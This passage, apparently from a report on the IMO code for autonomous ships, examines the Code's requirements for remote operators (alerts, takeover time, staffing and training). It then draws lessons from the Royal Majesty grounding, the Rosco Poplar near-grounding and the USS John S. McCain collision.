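Under the Code, a control station should provide "sufficient and accurate data", but the Code does not list the sights and sounds that must reach the shore. The applicant and the national authority have to decide whether a station needs, for example, a microphone on the ship to pick up another ship's whistle. The rules on the ship's motion are more specific. Chapter 19 calls for a stability system that continuously measures how far and how sharply the ship moves, raises an alert when the motion passes a set limit and can send the data ashore. A remote operator who cannot feel the ship roll should therefore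 at least get a warning when the rolling becomes dangerous.

No provision of the Code requires a display to show how old a position is. An authority could demand this because information must be "timely", but a designer using the Code as a checklist would not find it there.

Under chapter 17, the data link should keep its capacity after any single failure. Two satellite services that share one antenna would not meet this requirement, since one broken antenna would cut both. If capacity drops anyway, the system should send the most important data first, in an order the designers set in advance. A sensible order might put radar and steering commands ahead of maintenance records. The company should monitor the link against stated requirements and have measures ready for when it degrades, including entering a fallback state.

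### Alerts and what they miss

Chapter 13 mostly deals with operators getting too many alerts or the wrong ones. If practicable, one situation should produce only one alert, and the system should keep the total number of alerts low, especially the number of high-priority ones. For example, a power fault can disturb the radar, the steering and several pumps at once. Under this rule, the operator should get one alert about the fault, with enough information to understand the consequences and choose a response, instead of separate alerts about its effects.

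A sound should guide the operator to the desk that handles the problem, and only the operator in charge of the task should be able to silence or acknowledge the alert there. Other relevant desks should show that the alert has been silenced or acknowledged. If a desk shows alerts from several ships, the system should group them by ship and let the operator pass a ship's alerts to a colleague. Anything abnormal that concerns more than one ship counts as an alarm. These rules should help a passive supervisor find out sooner which ship is in trouble.

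Alerts help only if the system detects the problem. Chapter 13's examples include alerts for entering a fallback state, being unable to enter one, and losing a backup. Another warns that a critical system is about to leave its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which that system can work as intended. A failure that the system does not detect, such as a plausible but wrong position, may trigger none of these alerts, and chapter 13 has no equivalent of RBAT's assumption that any unsafe condition may go unreported.

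The Code does provide an independent check for two other functions. A separate system or a human should be able to supervise the stability system continuously and detect poor performance. Fire detection and fire confirmation should be independent of each other, and an unanswered fire alarm should set off a second one. Chapter 16, on navigation, contains no equivalent, which is odd because a wrong position can easily put a ship aground. An authority could still require one, because chapter 7 calls for protection made up mainly of independent layers.

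### Time to understand and time to act

Under paragraph 8.7.4, crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and take control. Providing these is up to the people who design and organise the operation, since an operator cannot create more time after an alert has sounded.

The Code has similar wording for planned changes of command and watch. Before a master takes over a ship from shore, or a remote operator starts a watch, they should have enough time, resources and procedures to establish situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre. Chapter 18 adds the technical conditions that only one location can have control at a time, that the ship and the centre both clearly show which one has it, and that the ship stays under control throughout the transfer.

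A planned handover can usually wait until the incoming operator is ready, but one in an emergency cannot. The main provision for emergencies is paragraph 16.5, under which the means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, independent of that system and able to give control immediately.

An operator who can take control immediately still needs time to understand the situation. Suppose the software requests help 90 seconds before a collision. The operator needs 60 seconds to work out what is happening, and the ship then needs 45 seconds to turn clear. Even if the override works instantly, the operator is 15 seconds short. This design would satisfy paragraph 16.5 but not paragraph 8.7.4, and an authority that tested only the override button would miss the problem.

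*Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023), a study for EMSA known as CMOROC, gives one way to check for "ample time". It takes Rødseth and Wennersberg's comparison of the time available with the time an operator needs, and applies it to each subsystem separately. An alarm about a rising engine temperature might allow 20 minutes, enough for a resting engineer to get up and walk to the desk. A navigator has less than a minute if the flow of water near a bank or a shallow seabed suddenly affects the ship's steering.

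Jung and colleagues consider it essential to define such a deadline for every safety-relevant system and to organise the centre so that an operator can always meet it. The Code does not explicitly require either step, but both would be natural ways to show compliance with 8.7.4.

### Always prepared to take over

Paragraph 8.7.2 is harder to apply. Its premise is that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations, so crew and remote operators responsible for the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task".

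Nobody could comply with the paragraph if it were read literally, because every takeover carries some risk. A literal reading would also rule out passive supervision, since an operator who is busy with another ship is not "prepared", in the ordinary sense of the word, to take over this one. That would be strange, because the code defines "autonomous" as able to determine control actions without human intervention and has rules for desks that show alerts from several ships.

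It makes more sense to read 8.7.2 together with 8.7.4. An operator is then prepared if they can be ready before the deadline once an alert sounds, which is close to the condition that Rødseth and Wennersberg set for passive supervision. An authority would do well to write this interpretation into the approval documents. Otherwise, after an accident, a company could cite 8.7.2 to argue that the operator should have been ready, and the operator could cite 8.7.4 to argue that there was no time.

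The requirement to be "always able" raises a further difficulty because people lose skills they seldom use, and better automation gives operators less practice. The Code extends a ship's drills to the shore centre, which helps. Its only line on attention, in chapter 14, states that watchkeeping duties should be designed to maintain "operational attentiveness", but does not explain how.

### A second ship in the same centre

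If the assumptions behind an approval change in a way that affects the concept of operations (the document describing the ship and how it will run), the company should repeat the relevant part of the risk assessment. Paragraph 6.4.2 gives the example of a centre approved for one ship that then takes on a second, in which case it "may be necessary" to review the approval assumptions.

"May" is reasonable if the second ship comes with its own operator and equipment. If the same operator is to handle both ships, it looks too weak, because the first approval assumed that the operator would be free when the ship needed help. Suppose each ship needs the operator's full attention five per cent of the time, and the ships' needs are independent. With two ships, the probability that both need attention at once is

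$$0.05^2 = 0.0025$$

or about 22 hours in a year of continuous operation. With six ships, the probability that at least two need attention at once is

$$1 - 0.95^6 - 6 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^5 \approx 0.033$$

or about 287 hours a year. The number of ships has tripled, but the hours of conflict have grown thirteenfold. The real figure could be worse, since fog or a failed link in the centre can affect several ships together. A review after the second ship would therefore not cover the third or the sixth.

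The manning rules partly make up for the weak wording. A centre should have a minimum safe manning document for each ship it operates, and a centre with several ships also needs a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. Every national authority that issued one of these documents has to approve the plan. Without it, the same operator could be listed on three ships' manning documents, and each authority might believe its ship had that person's full attention.

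Manning levels should allow for fatigue, degraded systems and emergencies as well as normal operation. The Code sets no limit on operators' workload, but during approval the company also submits a summary of which tasks are done by people and which by machines, in enough detail for the authority to evaluate that workload.

### Goals without numbers

The same is true throughout the provisions on operators. They state a goal and leave the figure to the applicant and the authority.

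| Subject | Wording in the Code | What the applicant has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | "ample time" | How many seconds or minutes each function allows |
| Alerts | "minimize the number of alerts" | How many an operator can handle in an hour |
| Data link | "adequate to ensure the safe operation" | The longest acceptable delay and the lowest bandwidth |
| Manning | "sufficient" crew and operators | How many ships one operator may supervise |
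| Training | "additional training in remote operations" | Its length, content and pass mark |

The code sets some numbers itself, such as the minimum of 30 days for which companies must keep recorded data, but leaves others to the applicant. For example, a sample traffic limit in the second annex reads "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles", and the applicant fills in the X.

Liam Talbot, who co-chairs the autonomous ships group at the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology (IMarEST), defends this approach in the institute's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, published in October 2026. He argues that vessels range from small survey craft to large remotely operated ships, and that the technology changes too quickly for rules built around particular solutions. A fixed number could also give false comfort. For example, a one-minute rule for every takeover would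 be stricter than necessary on an empty ocean and too lax to be safe beside a quay.

Talbot also sees a drawback. Engineers still have to work out how to show that a particular system meets a goal, for instance by deciding which wind speed or visibility marks the limit of safe operation and how the ship will detect that it is approaching that limit. If every operator, supplier, classification society and regulator does this separately, he warns, the sector could become fragmented. He proposes a shared, vendor-independent interpretation that would link each requirement to the functions that satisfy it, the evidence, and the people responsible for providing and accepting that evidence.

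Fragmentation among flag states would be a particular problem for operator failure. One state might accept six ships per operator and another only two, both in good faith, and neither could show from the Code that the other was wrong. The general standard, the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, does not settle how many ships an operator may supervise, because an officer on a conventional ship never has to watch six.

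Requiring companies to declare their own numbers would avoid most of the drawbacks of a universal limit. The Code's model certificates already have room for these numbers. The record for a remote operations centre has fields for network delay and bandwidth, and for limitations such as "human element" and the number of control stations, but no specific field for takeover time or ships per operator. If authorities collected those two figures during the experience-building phase, the drafters of the mandatory code would have data to compare.

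### Procedures, training and tests with operators

Knowledge starts with written procedures. Under paragraph 11.2, a company's safety management system should contain procedures and instructions for every foreseeable mode of operation, including the work of the shore centre, and contingency plans for emergencies that involve people in different places. The company should verify that these procedures and plans work. For example, an instruction for switching to the backup joystick is not much use if it omits the confirmation on a second screen.

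Remote operators should have at least the qualifications that STCW, the international convention on seafarer training, requires of officers at sea. The Code adds training in remote operation, and operators have to show that they have learned it. They should also become familiar with each ship the company assigns them to, including their emergency duties on it. If a ship has a crew, the crew and the remote operators should practise emergencies together.

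To connect these rules to STCW, an authority may treat a centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge or engine room, so that the convention's watchkeeping provisions can also apply ashore. It may also count remote work as sea service when officers renew their certificates. This makes it easier to keep qualified people in shore centres. But an officer could then go many years without feeling a ship respond to wind or shallow water, and seafaring experience is valuable to a remote operator largely because someone who has it knows what the sensors don't show.

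Under paragraph 9.12.2, remote operators should also take an active part in validating the systems in realistic situations before the authority issues the certificates. Simulation can form part of the testing but should not replace full-scale trials. The test plan should consider "incorrect and unexpected inputs and input sequences and timing", which is the closest the Code comes to a test for operator failure, since it would include an operator who presses the wrong key, or the right one too late.

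It does not specify how many operators should take part, how experienced they should be or what would count as failure. A company could use its two best captains on a calm afternoon, and their success would show little about how a newly trained operator would cope at four in the morning.

### What remote operators need to know

CMOROC is the most detailed attempt to specify what the Code's phrase "additional training" should cover. Jung and colleagues based it on three kinds of voyage: a container ship sailing between Germany and Norway, a ferry on a one-hour crossing of the Baltic, and a bulk carrier on a long voyage from the Baltic to the Republic of the Congo. They assumed that a centre ashore controls the ship, with or without a crew on board.

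The team interviewed specialists, held workshops and observed work on ships. It then modelled each task, including the information it requires and the people it involves, and compared the tasks with the competences in STCW. According to EMSA's summary of the study, *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres (CMOROC)*, more than 40 experts contributed and the study produced 38 process descriptions.

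Jung and colleagues also sorted the tasks by the kind of attention they require. Monitoring means keeping an overview of many values, while direct control, such as berthing a ship, requires concentration on one thing. They conclude that nobody can do both at once. They also recommend that the ships one person monitors be sister ships where possible, because switching between ships with different equipment can lead to misjudgements.

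This has a large effect on staffing. The study's example centre for four ferries that all berth at the same time has eleven people ashore: four senior navigators to berth the ferries and one in reserve, two people monitoring, a fleet supervisor, two senior engineers and a system administrator. For six container ships, the study includes only one person for direct control, although it assumes that up to two ships may berth at once. Under its own rule, this works only if someone else, perhaps the supervisor, takes the second ship.

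On knowledge, the main finding is that remote operators need almost everything that STCW already requires of officers at sea. The study found few parts of existing training that they could do without. The gaps are in what the convention does not cover sufficiently:

- understanding highly automated systems, their sensors and their interfaces well enough to intervene at short notice
- classifying alarms correctly and choosing a safe response to them
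- building situational awareness quickly from limited technical information
- assessing the risks of a system spread between ship and shore
- keeping the network of ship and shore computers running, for which the training of today's electro-technical officers is only a starting point

Building situational awareness quickly would matter most to a passive supervisor.

To close these gaps, Jung and colleagues propose a 15-week basic course, followed by 15 weeks of in-service training. Navigators and engineers would need an officer's certificate to enter. Senior staff would take a 15-week advanced course, with eight more weeks in service. The requirements would apply to operators of ships 30 metres or longer, and local authorities could set lower ones for smaller craft.

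Training has limits, because an operator who knows how to respond to a flooded compartment may still be unable to tell which compartment is flooding. Jung and colleagues expect operators ashore to have difficulty assessing structural damage or flooding, and to have only a limited ability to handle emergencies.

The finding about seafarer training also deserves some caution. The study derived its tasks from the work of conventional ships, and its experts came largely from shipping companies, maritime universities and the marine industry, so it was likely to conclude that remote operators need seafarers' skills. It did not compare how experienced officers and people without sea time perform at the same desk. The authors present the courses as proposals for discussion and doubt that enough is known for final guidelines.

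### The revision of the seafarer training convention

In late 2026, there was still no detailed international training standard for remote operators. According to DNV's *IMO Sub-committee on human element, training and watchkeeping (HTW11)*, a report on a February 2025 meeting, the sub-committee expected the MASS Code to contain only high-level training provisions. It planned to develop the details after the technical requirements were final. In the meantime, an existing STCW regulation on trials also covers trials of autonomous ships.

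IMO is revising the whole STCW Convention at the same time. The review began in April 2022, according to IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code*, and its first phase ended at the February 2025 meeting. IMO's Secretary-General told delegates that the second phase, the rewriting, started a year later (Dominguez, 2026, *Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)*).

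The Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026) counted 154 proposals on the deck and engine chapters alone. The main provisional result would let trainee officers replace up to three months of sea service with simulator training ashore before their first certificate. More than 37 flag states supported this change. It would affect remote operators indirectly because the Code uses STCW qualifications as their minimum, so new recruits might have more practice at screens but less experience at sea.

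The changes should come as one package in 2029 or 2030, according to Nautilus Federation's *tales from the international training review*. That would be in time for the MASS Code to become mandatory in 2032. If the package leaves out remote operators, the Code could become binding without any agreement on what "additional training" should cover.

Some national and private standards already exist. The British Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *RO Role Descriptor* (2025) divides remote operators by level of responsibility and lists the functions of each. Its accompanying *RO Training Descriptor* sets out a phased scheme of approved courses, simulator work and experience in a working centre. DNV has had a certification scheme for operators of such centres since 2021. No flag state has to accept either qualification, so an operator who holds one may have to train again to work on another country's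 ships.

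## The Royal Majesty grounding of 1995: a crew misled by its instruments

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, at 22:25 on 10 June 1995, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it to be. The officers were properly certified, the weather was clear and the engines were working, but the officers had not noticed that an instrument was failing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traced the position error to an antenna cable that had come loose the day before.

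The ship was carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, a voyage of 677 miles that normally took 41 hours. Nobody was hurt, but worsening seas prevented the passengers from transferring to ferries, and tugs did not pull the ship free until the following evening. Repairs cost about $2 million, and lost revenue came to about $5 million.

The ship had a full crew, but its officers' work was much like active supervision. An autopilot followed a programmed route, and the officer on watch checked its progress from a central console.

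### From a loose cable to a 17-mile error

The ship found its position by GPS. The antenna cable ran unsecured across the roof of the bridge, where people occasionally walked, and had been painted over at least twice. At 12:52 on 9 June, less than an hour after departure, the signal failed. It returned briefly at 13:09 and was permanently lost by 13:12. The NTSB could not establish whether maintenance work, someone tripping over the cable or something else had pulled it loose.

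Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning. It calculated the ship's position from the last known one, using speed from the ship's log and heading from the gyrocompass. This method works well for a short time, but it misses sideways drift caused by wind and current.

The receiver signaled the change by chirping for about one second and showing "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no satellite solution) on its screen. It also closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

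The GPS receiver also marked its data as invalid. Degani explains in *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty* that each message to the autopilot contained a GPS label, the time, the position and a marker for "valid" or "invalid". The autopilot came from another manufacturer, STN Atlas, whose engineers expected a GPS receiver that had lost its satellite signal to send blank positions or stop sending. Their software did not read the marker, so the autopilot treated the estimated positions as satellite positions.

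The mismatch arose partly because the industry's data standard had no agreed code for a receiver that had switched to dead reckoning. The NTSB still faulted STN Atlas, because the company claimed compatibility with a standard that included the validity marker.

The autopilot had one more check. It calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Let $x_0$ be the last satellite position, $v$ the velocity from the speed log and gyrocompass, and $c$ the drift that those instruments missed. After the cable failed, the receiver and the autopilot both calculated

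$$x_0 + \int v\,dt$$

while the ship was actually at

$$x_0 + \int (v+c)\,dt$$

The two calculated positions agreed, so the alarm did not sound as the error grew, and a tighter alarm limit would not have helped. The error reached 17 miles in about 33 hours, an average drift of roughly half a knot. The NTSB estimated that wind-driven current alone could have moved the ship about eight miles a day to the west-southwest, and wind on its tall sides added to this. The compass did not show the drift because the ship was pointing in the right direction as it moved sideways.

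### Warnings that were there all day

The GPS receiver stood on the chart table behind the central console. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) reports that it was behind a curtain and that its warning letters were about one-sixth the size of the position digits. The digits looked the same as they had before GPS was lost. The warning chirp came during the busy period after departure, and an officer at the console would probably not have heard it even on a quiet bridge. The console display did not change noticeably when GPS was lost.

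The officers walked to the receiver every hour to copy the position it showed onto the paper chart. They knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. If they kept to the hourly routine, they missed the letters more than 30 times.

On earlier voyages, when the ship's structure blocked the satellites for a few minutes, the map on the radar screen jumped about and the autopilot's position alarm usually sounded. These episodes became much rarer after the company moved the antenna in February 1995. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that they had led the crew to believe that GPS was unreliable only when the map jumped. On this voyage the map was steady and the alarm silent, which seemed to confirm that all was well.

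A Loran-C receiver, which determined the ship's position from land-based radio signals, sat next to the GPS. It was working after the grounding and showed the correct position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because Degani puts the error at 14 miles by 17:00. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers. The hourly plotting was not an independent check, because it only copied the GPS position onto the chart.

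Lützhöft and Dekker think that an officer could hardly grasp the difference from two sets of numbers without plotting them, which seems too generous to the officer. Near Nantucket, a 15-mile error to the west changes the longitude by about 20 minutes, or a third of a degree, and a navigator who compared the numbers should notice that.

The depth sounder could also have exposed the error. Its alarm was normally set to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but it had been left at zero, the harbour setting. At the three-metre setting, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The ship would travel more than nine miles in that time at 14 knots, which left plenty of room to turn away. He could also have displayed the depth on the console by pressing a button.

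### The last four hours

As the ship approached land, evidence from outside the navigation system began to contradict the display.

| Time on 10 June | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A buoy appears on radar where the map shows the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but it is a different buoy, 15 miles from the entrance | The chief officer accepts it as the entrance buoy without identifying it by eye |
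| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light and then several high red lights to port | The second officer, now on watch, acknowledges the reports but does nothing |
| 20:42 to 20:46 | Fishing vessels call a "cruise boat" by radio and give its true position | Nobody answers the calls |
| By 21:45 | The next traffic-lane buoy has not appeared | The second officer tells the master that he has seen it |
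| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report but does nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship veers and heels | The second officer steers by hand, and the master runs to the bridge |

The chief officer's mistake is the easiest to understand. The error in the ship's position happened to be almost the same as the distance between the two buoys, so the radar echo from one appeared where he expected the other. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy. But he didn't tell the master or the second officer that he hadn't seen it, and they took the sighting as confirmed.

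The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not answer the radio calls. The calls did not sound urgent, were mixed with a conversation in Portuguese, and gave a position about 17 miles from where he believed he was.

The red lights came from radio towers on Nantucket that were not normally visible from the traffic lanes about 30 miles away. The second officer had reduced the radar range from 12 miles to six. When the master switched on the other radar at 12 miles, he saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a hard turn to starboard, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could carry it out.

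### Carelessness or a misleading display?

Critics have criticized the NTSB's explanation for opposite reasons. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* complained that the analysis focused on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics". Lützhöft and Dekker objected that the NTSB cited research on why people monitor automation badly but still blamed the officers for not trying hard enough.

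Lützhöft and Dekker reconstruct how the evening looked to the second officer. An experienced colleague had given him the ship's position, and the map agreed with it. Reducing the radar range is normal practice near land, to show nearby dangers in more detail. Lookouts report many harmless lights. The radar could have failed to pick up the missing buoy, which is how he explained its absence in his testimony. In their view, he did not ignore any warnings, because nothing he saw seemed like a warning to him.

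This account explains the first day well. All three watch officers and the master missed the same small letters, and four people are unlikely to have been careless in the same way by chance. The design kept the change of mode off the console, gave the receiver a barely audible alarm and compared two positions that came from the same instruments. Watching the console more closely would not have revealed any of this.

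The officers' neglect matters more in the evening. The display did not stop them from comparing the two receivers, resetting the depth alarm or looking up an unexpected light on the chart. The false report about the second buoy is the hardest to excuse. The master had asked about the buoys to check that the ship was on its route. The second officer testified that he reported seeing the buoy partly because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", so his answer gave the master the GPS position again as if it were a sighting.

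The officer's report of the buoy was false, and it took away the master's chance to investigate. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, to the officer, reporting the buoy may have meant much the same as reporting that the ship had passed its position.

Neither explanation is enough alone. A more careful second officer would probably have prevented the grounding, but the next cable failure could have misled another crew. A loud alarm would have alerted the officers to the fault soon after they left Bermuda, whoever was on watch.

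The officers had hours to correct the course, and they knew how to fix a position by other means. But they had no clear indication that they needed to, and they did not know enough about the automation to distrust a steady map. None of them had served on a ship with an integrated bridge system before. The second officer had been on board for less than six weeks, and his training on the system was three weeks on the job with no test at the end. STN Atlas offered classroom and simulator courses, but the cruise line had not bought them and no international rule required it to.

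### What the Board concluded and recommended

The NTSB reached a more balanced finding than either group of critics suggests. It gave the probable cause as the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them in it, deficiencies in the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on evidence that the ship was off course. It named inadequate international standards for training and for bridge systems as contributing factors.

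The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the cruise line provide formal training, protect cables and require officers to verify positions with more than one source. It asked Raytheon, which made the GPS receiver, for alarms that continue until somebody silences them. It asked STN Atlas to make its equipment compare independent position receivers and alert the crew when their accuracy or mode changed. It also asked the organisations responsible for the data standards to add an explicit label for dead-reckoning positions.

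The NTSB also asked the US Coast Guard to propose international requirements for several independent position inputs, automatic comparison between them and a systematic analysis of how each part could fail. It concluded that such an analysis would probably have revealed the weaknesses of the Royal Majesty's system before the accident.

### If the operator had been ashore

A remote operator would have had less information in some ways. No lookouts would have been aboard to report red lights or pale water, and a camera would have helped only if it showed them clearly at night and somebody was watching. The letters on the GPS receiver would have reached the shore only if the designers had included them in the transmitted data.

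However, a ship can send ashore its radar pictures, depth readings and a position from a second source, and software can compare them continuously. A remote operator with these comparisons might have done better than the Royal Majesty's officers, but an operator with several screens that all used the same GPS position would not have.

*Near grounding of Rosco Poplar* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2024) describes a case involving people on a ship and ashore. In May 2022 the 225-metre bulk carrier was passing through the Great Barrier Reef at night when one of its three GPS units began to give wrong positions, probably because of an antenna fault. A switch sent this unit's positions to both electronic charts, both radars and the transmitter that broadcasts the ship's position. The pilot's portable display used them too, because he had not set it up to work independently.

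To check the position, the second mate read the distance and bearing of a light off the electronic chart, so the check repeated the chart's error. The pilot finally noticed that a navigation light was showing red, which meant unsafe water. The ship passed less than 200 metres from a reef that it would normally clear by about 1,500 metres.

The shore traffic centre received the same false position. At 03:13, just after the GPS signal had dropped out and returned with the correct position, the centre's software raised a grounding alert. The operator saw the ship jump towards the reef and then move away, and assumed that the software was at fault. The operator did not start calling the ship until 03:30 and made contact six minutes later. The delay did no harm because the ship had already turned, but the operator had no independent information with which to distinguish a real danger from a computer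 error.

A louder alarm would have solved the problem on the Royal Majesty, where the receiver had detected the loss of satellites. On the Rosco Poplar, the faulty unit kept reporting acceptable accuracy, so even good alert rules, like those in the MASS Code, would not have triggered an alert. Spoofing, in which someone sends false satellite signals, can also make a receiver report a wrong position that looks legitimate, according to the RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime*.

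The Rosco Poplar's radar showed a clue that could have helped a remote operator. Radar measures another ship's position relative to one's own, while that ship broadcasts its position on the globe. If one's own GPS position is wrong, the radar echo and the broadcast position don't line up on the screen. The ATSB found such a gap in a radar image from 02:35, about 37 minutes before the GPS signal dropped out. Software could detect such a gap and alert an operator ashore, provided another ship was nearby and its broadcast position was correct.

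## The USS John S. McCain collision of 2017: a transfer of control nobody understood

Just before 05:24 on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned across the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The tanker's bow tore a hole 28 feet (8.5 metres) wide in the destroyer's port (left) side. Ten sailors died in a sleeping compartment below the waterline, and 48 others were injured. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* puts the damage to the destroyer at more than $100 million.

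Control of the destroyer's steering moved from the helmsman's seat to the next one without anyone on the bridge realising. The helmsman noticed within about 20 seconds that he could no longer steer, although the steering was working perfectly. The crew then had three minutes before the collision, whereas the officers of the Royal Majesty had hours to notice that their ship was off course.

The US Navy published its account in *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017), which also covers the USS Fitzgerald's collision two months earlier. Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau followed with *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), and the NTSB completed its investigation in 2019.

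### How control moved between stations

The destroyer's touch-screen system for steering and propulsion had been in service since 2016. The crew could steer from five stations. Two of them, the helm and the lee helm, were adjacent seats at the main console on the bridge. Two others were also forward, and the fifth was an emergency station called aft steering. The helmsman normally controlled both the rudders and the engines, but the captain could order the lee helmsman to take over the engines, as was usual in narrow or crowded waters.

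The steering mode determined how easily control could move between stations. In computer-assisted mode, a person at each station had to act to transfer control. In backup manual mode, the wheel worked through analogue circuits instead of the steering computer, and any station could take control without the agreement of the station that had it. The Navy's report describes a choice from a drop-down menu followed by "the Lee Helm's acceptance of the request", which is compatible with this account if the station taking control was also the one that had to accept.

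The written guidance made computer-assisted the normal mode. According to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a digest of the Navy and NTSB reports, the captain preferred backup manual, as did captains of similar ships. The captain told investigators that it gave a "more direct form of communication" between the console and the steering. At 04:36, as the ship approached the strait, he ordered the change to backup manual. The more basic mode probably looked like a cautious choice for difficult waters, but it removed the need for a second person to agree to a transfer of control.

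Each of the ship's two propeller shafts had its own throttle, which the operator moved by sliding a bar on the screen. Normally the throttles were "ganged", or coupled, so moving one moved both. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau explains that transferring control of the engines to another station uncoupled the throttles, and the person taking over had to couple them again by hand. The screen had an indicator for the coupling, but the technical manual did not explain it.

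Other displays showed the speed of each shaft and the pitch (blade angle) of each propeller. NTSB investigators who visited a similar destroyer could read these displays from almost anywhere on the bridge. A glance at them would have revealed that the thrust was unequal.

### From the captain's order to the collision

At 05:18 the destroyer was making 20 knots and overtaking slower ships on their way into the strait. It was dark, and the seas were calm. The helmsman had to hold between one and four degrees of right rudder to stay on course against the current. About a minute later, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the throttles at the same time, so he ordered the lee helmsman to take over the engines. Nobody had planned this change or discussed it at the previous afternoon's briefing.

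The Navy reconstructed what followed almost second by second.

| Time | Event | Course |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | The lee helm takes control of steering, in computer-assisted mode, and the rudders move to the centre | 230° |
| 05:20:47 | The lee helm takes control of the port shaft | |
| 05:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering; the tanker is about 530 metres away | 229° |
| 05:21:55 | The first sailor reaches aft steering | |
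| 05:22:04 | The lee helm takes control of the starboard shaft | 216° |
| 05:22:07 | After an order to slow to 10 knots, only the port shaft slows | |
| 05:22:45 | The executive officer, the second in command, notices that the ship is slowing too little; the captain orders 5 knots | 204° |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering takes control of steering | 194° |
| 05:23:16 | The helm takes it back | |
| 05:23:24 | The lee helmsman matches the two throttles | 183° |
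| 05:23:27 | Aft steering takes control again | |
| 05:23:44 | Right rudder has almost stopped the turn | 177° |
| 05:23:58 | The ships collide | |

Nobody had ordered a transfer of steering. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate, who supervised the two seats, both told investigators that they were transferring control of the engines. The NTSB could not establish which of them had transferred the steering. Control of the steering transferred eight seconds before control of the first shaft, which would fit someone selecting the wrong item on the screen while trying to transfer the engines.

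With the rudders centred, the ship began to turn slowly to port, at about a quarter of a degree per second. Its course changed by 12 degrees in the first minute after the helmsman's report and by 22 degrees in the second. To gain time, the captain ordered the ship to slow down, which was a sensible response to a loss of steering, but the lee helmsman did not know that the throttles were no longer linked. He slowed only the port shaft. For more than a minute the starboard shaft kept driving the ship at the old speed, which turned it faster to port, towards the tanker.

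The last error came from aft steering. When the sailor there took control for the second time, the rudder order at that station was 33 degrees to port. The Navy's report blames him for not checking the rudder position before he took over. The Singapore investigators add that the order was left over from when he had turned the rudder to test the station. Right rudder stopped the ship's swing to port 14 seconds before the collision.

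The tanker's crew had little chance to help. The destroyer was not broadcasting its identity and position, and its crew did not announce the steering problem by radio, although the captain's standing orders required this. They did switch on the two red lights that mark a ship unable to manoeuvre. The tanker's master tried to call the destroyer at 05:21 but got no answer. He thought it was crossing ahead of him on purpose and would get past. He reduced his engine to half ahead only moments before the impact.

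The Singapore investigators thought the tanker's master should have sounded a warning and slowed down sooner. They put another master in the same situation in a simulator. That master also slowed down instead of turning, but put the engine full astern. The NTSB was more lenient, finding that the tanker's master could not reasonably have recognised the danger before it was too late to avoid it.

### How missing knowledge used up the time

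The collision came 199 seconds after the transfer of steering control. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the ship's safety, learned of the loss of steering 21 seconds after the transfer. Aft steering took control 121 seconds later, and control shifted three times in the last 57 seconds.

The crew spent the first 15 of the 121 seconds switching to the spare steering units, which could not help because the units in use were working. Sailors then had to get to aft steering, and the ship had no complete list of who should go there. All this time, the lee helmsman could have turned the rudders from his seat. The Singapore investigators found that nobody on the bridge checked whether the steering had failed.

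A much faster remedy was a button within the helmsman's reach, labelled "emergency override to manual". Pressing it was the first step in the ship's emergency procedure. According to the NTSB findings reprinted in PassageMaker, this would have restored control and probably prevented the collision. The helmsman did not press it because he thought it would transfer control to aft steering. The officer of the deck told him to skip this step because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode. It had been until 05:20:39, when the unnoticed transfer of control also changed the mode.

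The override is useful partly because the crew does not need a correct diagnosis before using it. It was the right response both on the McCain, where the crew wrongly believed the steering had failed, and on the cargo ship BBC Africa, where the control system really did fail. BBC Africa lost its steering in the Houston Ship Channel in August 2023 as the crew moved control from the side of the bridge to the centre. The Maritime Executive reported that the rudder went 30 degrees to port, an indicator light went out, and the chief officer pressed the transfer button several times. The master used the emergency override after about a minute and regained control of the rudder, but the ship still struck a moored bulk carrier, according to Insurance Journal's *NTSB: Steering Control System Failure Led to Collision in Houston Ship Channel* (2025).

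The McCain's three minutes also bear on Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate of less than a minute for an operator ashore. The destroyer had a bridge team of 14, a direct view of the sea and a captain who had been on the bridge for four hours. Three minutes was still too little time, because nobody knew the console well enough to ask the right question. The time an operator needs therefore depends partly on training. A company that times only people who know the equipment well will get a figure that is too low for everyone else.

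### Training, procedures and fatigue

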